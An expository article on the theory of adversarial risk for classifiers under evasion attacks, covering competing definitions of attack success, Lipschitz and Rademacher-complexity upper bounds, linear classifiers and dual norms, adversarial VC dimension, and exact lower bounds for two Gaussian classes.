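# Adversarial risk bounds and the vulnerability of classifiers to evasion

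## What an adversarial risk bound says

An adversarial risk bound is a theorem that limits, from above or from below, how often a classifier errs when an attacker may alter every input a little. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, as a spam filter sorts mail into spam and legitimate mail. In an evasion attack, someone who profits from a wrong answer alters an input to a trained classifier to cause one. Tampering with the training data is called poisoning. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) traces the subject to spam filtering. The term "adversarial example" came later, when Szegedy and colleagues found that tiny changes to an image could make a neural network misclassify it.

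A toy filter flags a message only if it contains a link to a fraudulent site, the word "prize" and the word "urgent". A spammer whose message contains all three can get it past the filter by changing "urgent" to "urgnt". The link still works, and the fraud is the same.

The spammer cannot change everything, since a message without the link earns nothing. The budget ε represents this constraint as the largest change the attacker may make to an input, measured by some distance $d$. For the toy filter, $d$ counts altered features, so misspelling one word is a change of size 1. For images, $d$ is usually either the Euclidean length of the change (the $\ell_2$ norm) or the largest change to any single pixel value (the $\ell_\infty$ norm).

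Let $D$ be the distribution that produces inputs $x$ with labels $y$, and let $\ell$ be a loss, for instance the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The clean risk of a classifier $f$ is its expected loss on unaltered inputs:

$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

Adversarial risk replaces each input by the worst one within the budget, and the empirical adversarial risk averages the same worst-case loss over a finite sample of $n$ examples:

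$$R_\varepsilon(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\ell(f(x'),y)\Big],\qquad \hat R_\varepsilon(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{d(x_i,x')\le\varepsilon}\ell(f(x'),y_i).$$

The maximum is inside the average, so the attacker knows the classifier and chooses a new alteration for each input. Adversarial risk equals clean risk at ε = 0 and never decreases as ε increases. The learner does not know $D$ and has only the sample. Adversarial training, for example, searches for the $f$ with the smallest $\hat R_\varepsilon(f)$. For deep networks even the inner maximum is hard to compute, so practitioners bound it from below with attacks, which may miss the worst alteration, and from above with certificates, which prove that no harmful alteration exists.

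With two classes and 0-1 loss, adversarial risk is the probability that an input lies on the wrong side of the decision boundary or within ε of the wrong side. In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, Pydi and Jog (2022) show that this probability is not always defined in the standard theory, because widening a Borel set by ε can produce a set that is not Borel. They fix this by using a larger family of measurable sets. They also compare attackers who follow a fixed rule, attackers who randomise, and attackers who shift the whole distribution of inputs by at most ε, and work out when all of these cause the same risk. For the classifiers people use in practice, the differences matter mostly for mathematical rigour.

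### Three definitions of a successful attack

The formula above compares the answer on the altered input with the label of the original. Researchers have made other comparisons too, sometimes under the same name. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted them out. Write $h$ for the classifier and $c$ for the true labelling rule. An altered input $x'$ within the budget is a success for the attacker

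- under the corrupted-instance definition, if $h(x')\neq c(x)$: the input keeps its original label, and the classifier misses it;
- under the error-region definition, if $h(x')\neq c(x')$: the classifier is wrong about what the altered input now is;
- under the prediction-change definition, if $h(x')\neq h(x)$: the answer merely moves, whether or not it was right to begin with.

In each case the risk is the probability that a random $x$ has such an $x'$ nearby.

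The toy filter is enough to pull the definitions apart. Suppose a message is spam exactly when it contains the fraudulent link, that all eight combinations of link, "prize" and "urgent" are equally common, and that the attacker may add or remove one of the three. Compare the filter that demands all three features with a perfect filter that checks only for the link. Counting through the eight messages gives:

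| | Clean risk | Corrupted instance | Error region | Prediction change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demands all three features | 3/8 | 5/8 | 7/8 | 4/8 |
| Checks only for the link | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The message with "prize" and "urgent" but no link shows where the numbers come from. Adding the link makes the three-feature filter flag the message. The corrupted-instance definition counts this as an error because the original message was legitimate. Under the error-region definition, the filter is correct because the altered message really is spam. The filter misses a message with only the link, and still misses it after any single change. The prediction-change definition therefore does not count this message, although the filter is wrong about it throughout.

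In the second row, the perfect filter has the worst possible risk under two definitions and the best possible under the other, so the definitions disagree even about which filter to install. Gourdeau and colleagues make the same point with parity functions, which compute whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd. Flipping any one of those bits changes the true answer, so the true function has a corrupted-instance risk of 1 at any budget of one bit or more. Pydi and Jog note that, in general, a corrupted-instance risk of zero is possible only if the two classes lie at least 2ε apart. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) points out that when the attacker may turn any input into any other, the corrupted-instance risk is lowest for a classifier that always gives the same answer, whereas the error-region risk is still lowest for the true function.

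The disagreement can also be large with an ordinary learning algorithm. Diochnos and colleagues ran one that starts from the rule "all 100 features must be present" and removes each feature that a positive example lacks. When the true rule involved 20 or more features, positive examples were so rare that the algorithm almost always kept its starting rule. The attacker then had to change about 50 bits on average under the corrupted-instance and prediction-change definitions, but only about half the number of features in the true rule (about 10 bits for a 20-feature rule) under the error-region definition.

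The definitions agree when small alterations never change the true label and, for prediction change, when the classifier is also right on the unaltered inputs. A photograph of a cat with imperceptible noise is still a photograph of a cat, so the choice of definition matters little for images at small budgets. Checking for an error-region attack requires the true label of every altered input, while the corrupted-instance risk needs only the label that came with the data. That is a good reason why most upper bounds use the corrupted-instance risk, which is what "adversarial risk" means without a qualifier. Several lower bounds use the error region, and comparing them with those upper bounds requires checking that no alteration within the budget changes the true label.

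### Upper bounds and lower bounds

An upper bound guarantees the defender that the adversarial risk of a classifier, or of every classifier in a class, is at most some value. A lower bound favours the attacker by showing that the risk is at least some value. The most general lower bounds apply to the adversarial risk floor, $\inf_f R_\varepsilon(f)$, which is the lowest adversarial risk that any classifier can reach on a given distribution and budget. The floor depends only on the distribution and the budget, so no training method or network design can get below it.

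Some lower bounds require the classifier to have an error region that an attacker can push inputs into. Diochnos and colleagues prove such a bound for inputs that are uniformly random strings of $n$ bits. It covers every labelling rule and every classifier that makes some mistakes without an attack. If the clean risk is 1%, the error-region risk reaches 50% once the attacker can change about $1.17\sqrt n$ bits, which is 117 bits when $n$ is 10,000. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extends the argument to a much wider family of distributions.

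A large upper bound on adversarial risk does not show that a classifier is vulnerable. If a theorem puts a filter's adversarial risk at no more than 60%, the true figure may still be 5%, and the proof may be too coarse to show it. Only a lower bound or a successful attack can establish vulnerability. Even then, a small lower bound is not evidence of robustness, because the classifier's actual risk may be much higher. Occasionally one theorem gives both bounds for a single trained model. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) bounds the adversarial risk above and below, with high probability, using two functions of a count that the learner can obtain from the training data.

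### The chain behind most upper bounds

Most upper bounds rest on two inequalities. Let $f(x)$ now stand for the scores from which the classifier reads its answer. Then

$$R_\varepsilon(f)\ \le\ \hat R_\varepsilon(f)+G \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat R_\varepsilon(f)\ \le\ \hat R(f)+\lambda\Lambda\varepsilon .$$

Here $\hat R(f)$ is the average clean loss on the sample, and $G$ is a generalisation term that allows for the difference between the sample and the distribution. Λ is the Lipschitz constant of the classifier, which is the largest ratio of change in its scores to change in its input. λ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss as a function of the scores.

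Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, prove the inequality with the Lipschitz constants for the whole distribution, and the same steps work on a sample. For any $x'$ within the budget,

$$\ell(f(x'),y)\ \le\ \ell(f(x),y)+\lambda\,\|f(x')-f(x)\|$$
$$\le\ \ell(f(x),y)+\lambda\Lambda\,\|x'-x\|\ \le\ \ell(f(x),y)+\lambda\Lambda\varepsilon .$$

The right-hand side no longer depends on $x'$, so it also limits the maximum over $x'$, and averaging over the sample finishes the proof.

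The bound depends on the classifier's regularity, meaning how little the output can change with the input, through Λ. It depends on the data distribution through $G$ and through the clean loss, which is small when the classes are easy to tell apart. The product λΛε doesn't depend on the distribution. It allows for the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, even in a region where no real input ever falls, and this accounts for much of the slack in these bounds. Cisse and colleagues also show that Λ can grow quickly with depth, because the constants of successive layers multiply. Ten layers that each stretch distances by a factor of 2 give a bound on Λ of 1,024.

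One technical obstacle remains. The 0-1 loss jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary and so has no Lipschitz constant. The usual cure is a loss that sits above the 0-1 loss and has a finite slope. Take two classes labelled −1 and +1 and a single score $f(x)$. The margin, the amount by which the score favours the correct class, is then $yf(x)$. Charge 1 for a margin of zero or less, nothing for a margin of at least γ, and let the charge fall in a straight line between them. This loss has slope 1/γ, and the Lipschitz inequality becomes

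$$\hat R_\varepsilon(f)\ \le\ \hat R_\gamma(f)+\frac{\Lambda\varepsilon}{\gamma},$$

where the left side counts errors under attack and $\hat R_\gamma$ is the average of the new loss on clean training data, which is never more than the share of examples with a margin below γ. What matters is the ratio of Λ to γ. A designer can multiply all the scores by one tenth and cut the Lipschitz constant tenfold, but the margins shrink by the same factor and every prediction stays as it was. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) uses this kind of rescaling to argue that the Lipschitz constant alone can be an insufficient guide to robustness.

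### Rademacher complexity

The generalisation term $G$ has to cover the fact that the learner chose $f$ after looking at the sample. The richer the class of functions on offer, the easier it is to find one that does well on these particular examples by luck. Rademacher complexity, which Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, put to work in risk bounds, measures this richness by asking how well the class can fit pure noise. Toss a fair coin $\sigma_i=\pm1$ for every example $z_i=(x_i,y_i)$ and let $\mathcal G$ be the class of loss functions that the available classifiers give rise to. In the form now standard (the 2002 version has an extra factor of 2 and an absolute value), the empirical Rademacher complexity is

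$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(\mathcal G)=\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\sup_{g\in\mathcal G}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,g(z_i)\Big].$$

A class with a single function has complexity 0, since one fixed function matches random signs no better than chance. A class that can produce every pattern of right and wrong answers on the sample has complexity ½, because some function in it has loss 1 exactly where the random sign is +1.

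The basic theorem, for losses between 0 and 1, is that with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, every classifier in the class satisfies

$$R(f)\ \le\ \hat R(f)+2\,\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(\mathcal G)+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

The proof in the textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* bounds the largest gap between true and sample risk over the whole class. Replacing one example changes this gap by at most 1/n, so the gap stays close to its average by McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result on functions of many independent variables. To bound the average, the proof compares the sample with a hypothetical second sample from the same distribution. Swapping an example with its counterpart changes nothing on average, so random signs can decide which pairs to swap, and this bounds the average gap by twice the expected Rademacher complexity. McDiarmid's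 inequality is then used again to replace the expected complexity with the complexity on the actual sample. The last term has a factor of 3 because the first use of the inequality contributes one unit and the second contributes two.

The argument does not depend on what the loss measures, so *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) replaces the ordinary loss with the worst-case loss and obtains the first inequality of the chain, with $G$ equal to twice the complexity of the worst-case losses plus the same square-root term. The difficulty is then to estimate that complexity, which can be larger than its clean counterpart. One can avoid estimating it by first applying the Lipschitz inequality to the distribution, which gives $R_\varepsilon(f)\le R(f)+\lambda\Lambda\varepsilon$, and then using the ordinary theorem to bound $R(f)$.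 Only the clean complexity then needs to be estimated, but the bound includes the pessimistic product $\lambda\Lambda\varepsilon$ even where calculating $\hat R_\varepsilon$ directly would give something much smaller.

In practice, the generalisation term can be larger than the empirical adversarial risk. Yin and colleagues cite a network trained adversarially on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, that kept about 96% accuracy under attack on its training images but only 47% on test images. These figures date from 2018 or earlier, but the 49-point gap shows why a low empirical adversarial risk proves little about performance on new images without a bound on $G$.

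Rademacher complexity also makes $G$ depend on the data distribution. It applies the coin tosses to the actual sample, so the same class of classifiers can have high complexity on one data set and low complexity on another. Bartlett and Mendelson stress this advantage over measures that ignore the data.

### Vacuous bounds and two tests

With 50,000 training examples and δ = 0.01, the square-root term is about 0.022. Suppose the clean margin loss is 0.05, the Rademacher complexity of the worst-case losses is 0.03, the budget is 0.1, the Lipschitz constant is 1 and the margin γ is 0.5. The bound on the error rate is then 0.05 + 0.2 + 0.06 + 0.022, or about 33%. With a Lipschitz constant of 10 and the other values unchanged, the bound is about 213%, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

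A bound like that is vacuous because it is true but tells us no more than that an error rate cannot exceed 1. Any of the terms can make a bound vacuous. With 23 examples, the square-root term alone exceeds 1 at this δ. A class that can fit every pattern of errors has complexity ½, and twice that is already 1. This is a problem for deep networks, which are often large enough to fit random labels. A sharper proof of the same theorem is unlikely to help, because Rademacher complexity bounds the worst gap in the class from below as well as from above, up to constants. If the complexity is large, some function in the class generalises badly. The trained network need not be that function, but a theorem about the whole class must hold for both. A lower bound can also be vacuous, if it only shows that the adversarial risk is at least 0 or at least a clean risk that was already known.

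A bound can be non-vacuous and still be far from the measured risk, so another test is how close the two are. An upper bound of 33% is close for a classifier that errs on 30% of attacked inputs, but if the classifier errs on only 2%, most of the 33% comes from looseness in the proof. A lower bound is compared with the measured risk of the best classifier anyone has trained on that data.

The other test is whether the bound ranks classifiers or data sets correctly, so that the one with the higher bound is easier to attack. A bound that is ten times too large for every network is useless as a guarantee but still helps a designer choose between networks. Conversely, the trivial bound of 1 is exactly right for classifiers that fail on every attacked input, but it is the same for every classifier, so it cannot be used to distinguish them from a sound one.

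## Linear classifiers: how weight norms and dimension enter

A linear classifier multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds the results and outputs the sign of the total. With $d$ features ($d$ now stands for dimension, not distance), weights $w$ and labels $y=\pm1$, the score is $w\cdot x=\sum_j w_jx_j$ and the margin is $y\,w\cdot x$. Some classifiers add a constant to the score, but this doesn't change how far an attack can move it. For a linear classifier, unlike a deep network, a short calculation gives the worst alteration exactly.

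### The worst alteration

Suppose the attacker may change every feature by at most ε, which is a budget in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Adding $\delta_j$ to feature $j$ changes the margin by $y\,w_j\delta_j$. The attacker does best with $\delta_j=-\varepsilon\,y\,\mathrm{sgn}(w_j)$, which lowers the margin by $\varepsilon|w_j|$. Changing one feature uses up none of the allowance for the others, so the attacker can do this to all of them at once:

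$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} y\,w\cdot x' \;=\; y\,w\cdot x-\varepsilon\|w\|_1 ,\qquad \|w\|_1=\sum_j|w_j| .$$

The worst-case perturbation reduces the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ for every input, so the adversarial risk is the probability that the clean margin is at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. The learner can compute the empirical adversarial risk by counting the training examples whose clean margin is at most this amount.

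For a budget in another norm $\ell_r$, the attack lowers the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_{r^*}$, where $\ell_{r^*}$ is the dual norm, given by $1/r+1/r^*=1$. An attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget moves the input directly against the weight vector and lowers the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$. An $\ell_1$ budget limits the total change over all features, so the best attack changes only the feature with the largest absolute weight.

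Suppose two linear classifiers for 28 by 28 pixel images ($d=784$) both have weights with $\ell_2$ norm 1. The first has a weight of 1/28 on every pixel. Its $\ell_1$ norm is 784/28 = 28, so an $\ell_\infty$ attack with ε = 0.1 reduces its margin by 2.8. The second has equal weights on ten pixels and zero weight on the rest. Its $\ell_1$ norm is $\sqrt{10}\approx3.16$, so the same attack reduces its margin by 0.32. An $\ell_2$ attack of size 0.1 reduces both margins by 0.1.

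A linear classifier fails when ε reaches its clean margin divided by the $\ell_1$ norm of its weights. The classifier with 784 weights is therefore not always easier to fool than the one with ten, because its clean margins may also be larger. If every pixel contributes evidence of size μ in favour of the correct class, the clean margins are 28μ and 3.16μ, and both classifiers fail when ε reaches μ. If only the ten pixels contribute evidence, the first classifier's clean margin falls to 0.36μ and it fails at about ε = 0.013μ, while the second still fails only at ε = μ.

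The formula also makes adversarial training tractable. Khim and Loh (2019), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, treat the attacked score as a new function of the input and the label, and bound the ordinary risk of that function. With the hinge loss, which charges $\max(0,1-\text{margin})$, adversarial training means minimising

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\max\big(0,\;1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)+\varepsilon\|w\|_{r^*}\big).$$

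This function is convex, so a standard solver can find its global minimum. The term $\varepsilon\|w\|_{r^*}$ resembles a regularisation penalty on large weights, except that an example whose margin stays above 1 under attack adds nothing to the loss. Accordingly, one of Khim and Loh's bounds includes $\varepsilon\|w\|_{r^*}$ only for training examples whose margin under attack is below 1, whereas the general Lipschitz inequality includes it for every training example.

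### What the attack adds to the complexity

The generalisation term $G$ still needs a bound. Let $\mathcal F$ be the linear scores whose weights satisfy $\|w\|_p\le W$, and let $\mathcal F_\varepsilon$ be the corresponding worst-case margins $y\,w\cdot x-\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. A loss with slope 1/γ multiplies the Rademacher complexity by at most 1/γ, so a bound on the complexity of $\mathcal F_\varepsilon$ is enough. Yin and colleagues prove that

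$$\max\Big\{\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(\mathcal F),\;c\,\varepsilon W\frac{d^{\,1-1/p}}{\sqrt n}\Big\}\;\le\;\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(\mathcal F_\varepsilon)\;\le\;\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(\mathcal F)+\varepsilon W\frac{d^{\,1-1/p}}{\sqrt n},$$

where $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1 that depends on neither the data nor the dimension. The complexity under attack is never smaller than the clean complexity, and the two sides of the bound differ by at most a constant factor.

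The proof starts by putting the worst-case margin into the definition of Rademacher complexity. With $u=\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_iy_ix_i$ and $v=\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_i$, this gives

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(\mathcal F_\varepsilon)=\mathbb E_\sigma\sup_{\|w\|_p\le W}\big[w\cdot u-\varepsilon v\|w\|_1\big].$$

The upper bound follows from taking the supremum of each term separately. The first supremum gives the clean complexity. The second gives the product of ε, the largest $\ell_1$ norm in the class, and the average of the positive part of $-v$. This average is at most $1/(2\sqrt n)$ because a sum of $n$ random signs typically has size about $\sqrt n$.

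The lower bound uses symmetry. Flipping all the coin tosses changes the signs of $u$ and $v$ but not the average, and replacing $w$ by $-w$ doesn't change the supremum. The complexity therefore also equals the average supremum of $w\cdot u+\varepsilon v\|w\|_1$, and that of $-w\cdot u+\varepsilon v\|w\|_1$. Averaging the first of these with the original expression cancels the norm term, so the complexity is at least the clean complexity. Averaging the two new expressions cancels $w\cdot u$, so the complexity is also at least the average supremum of $\varepsilon v\|w\|_1$.

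This symmetry argument comes from Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*. It avoids an error in the original proof, where Yin and colleagues replace the supremum with a formula that can be too large. With one feature, $W=1$, $u=0.1$ and $\varepsilon v=0.2$, the supremum is 0 but their formula gives 0.1. Their upper bound still holds, and the symmetry argument proves the lower bound.

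Dimension enters only through the largest $\ell_1$ norm that the constraint allows. Among weight vectors with $\|w\|_p\le W$, equal weights have the largest $\ell_1$ norm, $W d^{1-1/p}$. For $p=2$ this is $W\sqrt d$, which gives the 28 in the example above. For $p=1$ the exponent is zero, because the constraint directly limits the $\ell_1$ norm, which is what the attacker exploits. With 1,000 training examples, ε = 0.1, $W=1$ and the sharper factor of ½ from the proof, the attack adds at most 0.044 to the complexity under an $\ell_2$ constraint and at most 0.0016 under an $\ell_1$ constraint.

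The clean complexity has no explicit factor of $d$. For $p=2$ it is at most $W\max_i\|x_i\|_2/\sqrt n$, but this bound can still depend on dimension through the norms of the inputs. For example, doubling the resolution of a photograph in both directions quadruples the number of pixels and roughly doubles the $\ell_2$ norm of the image, so the bound grows like $\sqrt d$, as the attack term does. The attack term grows faster than this bound only when the $\ell_2$ norm of the inputs stays about constant as $d$ increases.

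### Other norms, and which one to constrain

Awasthi and colleagues extend the result to attacks in any $\ell_r$ norm with $r\ge1$. The upper bound becomes

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(\mathcal F_\varepsilon)\;\le\;\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(\mathcal F)+\frac{\varepsilon W}{2\sqrt n}\max\big(d^{\,1-1/r-1/p},\,1\big),$$

and the complexity is at least the larger of the clean term and $1/\sqrt2$ times the attack term. The dimension factor disappears when $1/r+1/p\ge1$, or equivalently when $p\le r^*$. For 784 features it takes these values:

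| Attack budget | Weights limited in $\ell_1$ | Weights limited in $\ell_2$ | Weights limited in $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | 1 | 28 | 784 |
| $\ell_2$ | 1 | 1 | 28 |
| $\ell_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This suggests penalising the weights in the norm dual to the attack norm, or in an $\ell_p$ norm with a smaller $p$. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (2024) derives a similar split into a clean term and an attack term for more general constraints on the weights, and concludes that penalties that keep the attack term small should help more as ε grows.

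But comparing an $\ell_1$ constraint with an $\ell_2$ constraint at the same $W$ is a little unfair, because the $\ell_1$ constraint allows far fewer classifiers. It is fairer to compare them at the $W$ each requires to reach the same clean margin $\gamma$. If only one feature carries evidence of size $\mu$, both require $W=\gamma/\mu$, and the attack term for an $\ell_\infty$ attack is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt d$ under the $\ell_1$ constraint. If all $d$ features carry evidence of that size, the $\ell_1$ constraint still requires $W=\gamma/\mu$ but the $\ell_2$ constraint requires only $W=\gamma/(\mu\sqrt d)$, so the attack terms are equal.

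The clean term may even be smaller under the $\ell_2$ constraint. Under an $\ell_1$ constraint, the standard bound that Awasthi and colleagues quote is $W\sqrt{2\ln(2d)/n}$ times the largest feature value, and for 784 features the square root of $2\ln(2d)$ is about 3.8. When every feature has about the same size and carries evidence, the $\ell_1$ bound on the clean term is therefore 3.8 times the $\ell_2$ bound. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024) explains more generally that the dual norm is not always best, because the clean complexity also depends on the norm chosen. The advice to use an $\ell_1$ constraint is sound when a few features carry most of the evidence, and a designer has to learn from the data whether they do.

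Khim and Loh reached a similar upper bound independently of Yin and colleagues. They limit two norms of the weights at once, $\|w\|_2\le M_2$ and $\|w\|_{r^*}\le M_{r^*}$, and for inputs of $\ell_2$ norm at most $B$ they obtain

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(\mathcal F_\varepsilon)\le\frac{M_2B}{\sqrt n}+\frac{\varepsilon M_{r^*}}{2\sqrt n}.$$

The bound depends on $d$ implicitly, through $M_{r^*}$. A class that contains the classifier with 784 equal weights must have $M_1\ge28$ against an $\ell_\infty$ attack, and the second term is again 0.044 in the earlier example. The two papers interpret nearly the same inequality differently. Khim and Loh stress that the extra term shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ and conclude that attacks have a limited effect on generalisation. Yin and colleagues stress the factor of $\sqrt d$ and also prove a lower bound, which Khim and Loh do not. Both readings are correct, because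 the term is negligible when the dimension is fixed and data is plentiful, but is about $\varepsilon W/2$ under an $\ell_2$ constraint when there are as many features as examples, however large the sample.

### Why the VC dimension does not grow

The VC dimension, a different measure of richness, seems to contradict all this. It is the largest number of points on which a class of classifiers can produce every pattern of answers. Lines in the plane can split three points in all eight ways if the points are not on one line, but they cannot split any four points in all sixteen ways, so their VC dimension is 3. Half-spaces in $d$ dimensions, the regions on one side of a flat boundary, have VC dimension $d+1$.

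*PAC-learning in the presence of adversaries* (Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal, 2018) defines an adversarial VC dimension that counts patterns of errors, where a classifier errs on an example if some alteration within the budget makes it wrong. The paper proves that for half-spaces in $d$ dimensions this equals the ordinary VC dimension, $d+1$, for any finite budget in any $\ell_p$ norm with $p\ge1$.

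The proof uses the dual-norm formula. With the weights scaled so that their dual norm is 1, the signed distance of example $i$ from the boundary is $y_i(w\cdot x_i-b)$, and the attack succeeds if this is at most ε. The distance is linear in $w$ and $b$, so as the classifier varies, the list of $n$ distances stays within a linear subspace of dimension at most $d+1$. If $n$ is larger than that, some non-zero vector $a$ is perpendicular to the whole subspace, and its sign can be chosen so that its entries sum to zero or more. Subtracting ε from every distance gives a shifted list whose dot product with $a$ is $-\varepsilon\sum_ia_i\le0$. A shifted list with the same signs as $a$ would have a positive dot product with it, so no classifier produces that pattern of errors. Conversely, $d+1$ suitably placed points allow every pattern if they are far enough apart for ε not to matter.

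The same theorem covers an attacker who can change some features without limit. Each such feature lowers the adversarial VC dimension by one, because a classifier that uses it fails on every input. *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* (2018), the preprint of the same work, has a second proof of the upper bound that allows more freedom in how a classifier treats points exactly on the boundary.

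The VC and Rademacher results are compatible because they depend on different quantities. The VC dimension ignores the size of the weights and the margins, and gives a bound on the generalisation gap of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, up to logarithms, with or without an attack. With 784 pixels and 1,000 examples, $\sqrt{785/1000}$ is already 0.89 before any constants. The clean Rademacher bound can be much smaller when the weights are small and the margins large. An $\ell_\infty$ attack on a class with an $\ell_2$ constraint removes this advantage by adding a term proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$.

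The two-sided theorem is also about scores, while the VC dimension is about errors. Multiplying every weight by 100 makes the complexity of the scores 100 times larger without changing any errors. A high score complexity therefore does not prove that the error rate generalises badly, and Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their lower bound applies to complexity and not to generalisation itself. They object that the VC result does not explain why robust generalisation is hard in practice. This is fair, since a bound that is the same with and without an attack cannot explain a difference between them. But the bound does not rule out a difference either. Schmidt and colleagues had found that the number of examples needed for two Gaussian classes can grow by a factor of $\sqrt d$, and a VC bound that already requires about $d$ examples is consistent with such an increase.

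### Measured gaps

Yin and colleagues tested their predictions on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits in ten classes. They trained linear classifiers adversarially against $\ell_\infty$ attacks and computed the worst alterations exactly. They used only 1,000 random training images to make the generalisation gap easy to see. In the first experiment they added a penalty of λ times the $\ell_1$ norm of the weights and varied both λ and ε, running each pair ten times with a fresh sample each time. The robust generalisation gap fell as λ rose. They found the same trend in a four-layer network trained on the full MNIST training set, where they had to estimate the worst case with projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly nudges the image in the direction that raises the loss.

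The second experiment left out the penalty and varied the dimension. Yin and colleagues shrank the 784-pixel images to 196 pixels by merging each block of four pixels into one, and enlarged them to 3,136 pixels by replacing each pixel of value $a$ with four of value $a/2$. Both operations preserve each image's $\ell_2$ norm. Under that condition, the theorem predicts that the attack term doubles each time the dimension quadruples, and in the experiment the gap rose with the dimension.

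These results support the direction of the bound, though less broadly than they may seem to. The enlarged images contain no new information, and halving the pixel values doubles the relative strength of the attack. For a linear classifier, a budget of ε on the enlarged images is exactly equivalent to a budget of 2ε on the originals. Because the pixel values are halved, preserving the score requires half the original weight on each of a pixel's four copies, which doubles the $\ell_1$ norm. The step from 784 to 3,136 pixels therefore has the same effect as a larger budget. Ordinary enlargement, which keeps the pixel values, would not make the attack relatively stronger.

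The first experiment does not include a comparison with an $\ell_2$ penalty, so it does not show whether the $\ell_1$ penalty helps because the $\ell_1$ norm is dual to the attack's norm or because any penalty that shrinks the weights narrows the gap. A narrow gap also does not guarantee a low adversarial risk, because a large enough λ makes all the weights zero, and the classifier then does equally badly on training and test images.

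As a prediction of size, the bound fails at this sample size. For two classes, take $W=\gamma=1$, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and images of $\ell_2$ norm 10. With 1,000 examples, $G$ is at most 0.63 from the clean complexity, 0.09 from the attack and 0.15 from the square-root term, or 0.87 altogether, which leaves almost no room for training error before the bound becomes vacuous. The experiments had ten classes, and for $K$ classes the corresponding theorem of Yin and colleagues has an attack term of

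$$\frac{2WK}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt K\,d^{\,1-1/p}}{\sqrt n}.$$

With an $\ell_2$ constraint on each class's weights and the other values unchanged, this term alone is 5.6, so the bound is vacuous. An $\ell_1$ constraint with the same $W$ and γ reduces the term to 0.2. However, classifiers that need many pixels will have smaller margins under that constraint, and a smaller γ raises the term.

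## Two Gaussian classes: a case where the adversarial risk floor is known exactly

For two Gaussian classes, a formula gives the exact value of the lowest adversarial risk a classifier can have. The bounds for linear classifiers limit only how much worse a classifier does on new inputs than on its training sample.

Suppose the labels +1 and −1 are equally likely, and inputs with label $y$ have a Gaussian distribution with mean $y\mu$ and covariance matrix Σ. The two classes have the same shape and spread, set by Σ, and differ only in their centres, μ and −μ. If the features are independent with variance 1, Σ is the identity matrix and each class spreads equally in every direction.

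Let $Q(t)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$, so that $Q(0)$ is 50% and $Q(2)$ is 2.3%. Without an attack, the lowest possible error rate is $Q(\|\mu\|_\Sigma)$, where $\|v\|_\Sigma=\sqrt{v\cdot\Sigma^{-1}v}$ measures length in standard deviations. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, prove that under attack the floor is

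$$\inf_f R_\varepsilon(f)=Q(\alpha^*),\qquad \alpha^*=\min_{\|z\|\le\varepsilon}\|\mu-z\|_\Sigma .$$

Here $\|z\|$ is the norm that defines the budget, such as $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$. The minimisation is convex, so a standard solver can find α*. The formula is a special case of a theorem that applies to any two distributions and is based on pairing inputs of opposite classes that an attacker can make identical.

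### The attack that shifts the means together

Suppose the attacker chooses one vector $z$ within the budget, subtracts it from every input with label +1 and adds it to every input with label −1. The attacked classes are still Gaussian with covariance Σ, but their means are now $\mu-z$ and $-(\mu-z)$. No classifier can separate these two classes with an error rate below $Q(\|\mu-z\|_\Sigma)$. An attacker who adapts to the classifier can do at least as much damage, so every classifier has at least this adversarial risk. The $z$ that solves the minimisation above brings the means closest together and therefore gives the highest bound.

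A linear classifier reaches this bound. Its clean margin is Gaussian with mean $w\cdot\mu$ and variance $w\cdot\Sigma w$, and the attack subtracts ε times the dual norm $\|w\|_*$ of the weights, which gives

$$R_\varepsilon(w)=Q\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu-\varepsilon\|w\|_*}{\sqrt{w\cdot\Sigma w}}\right).$$

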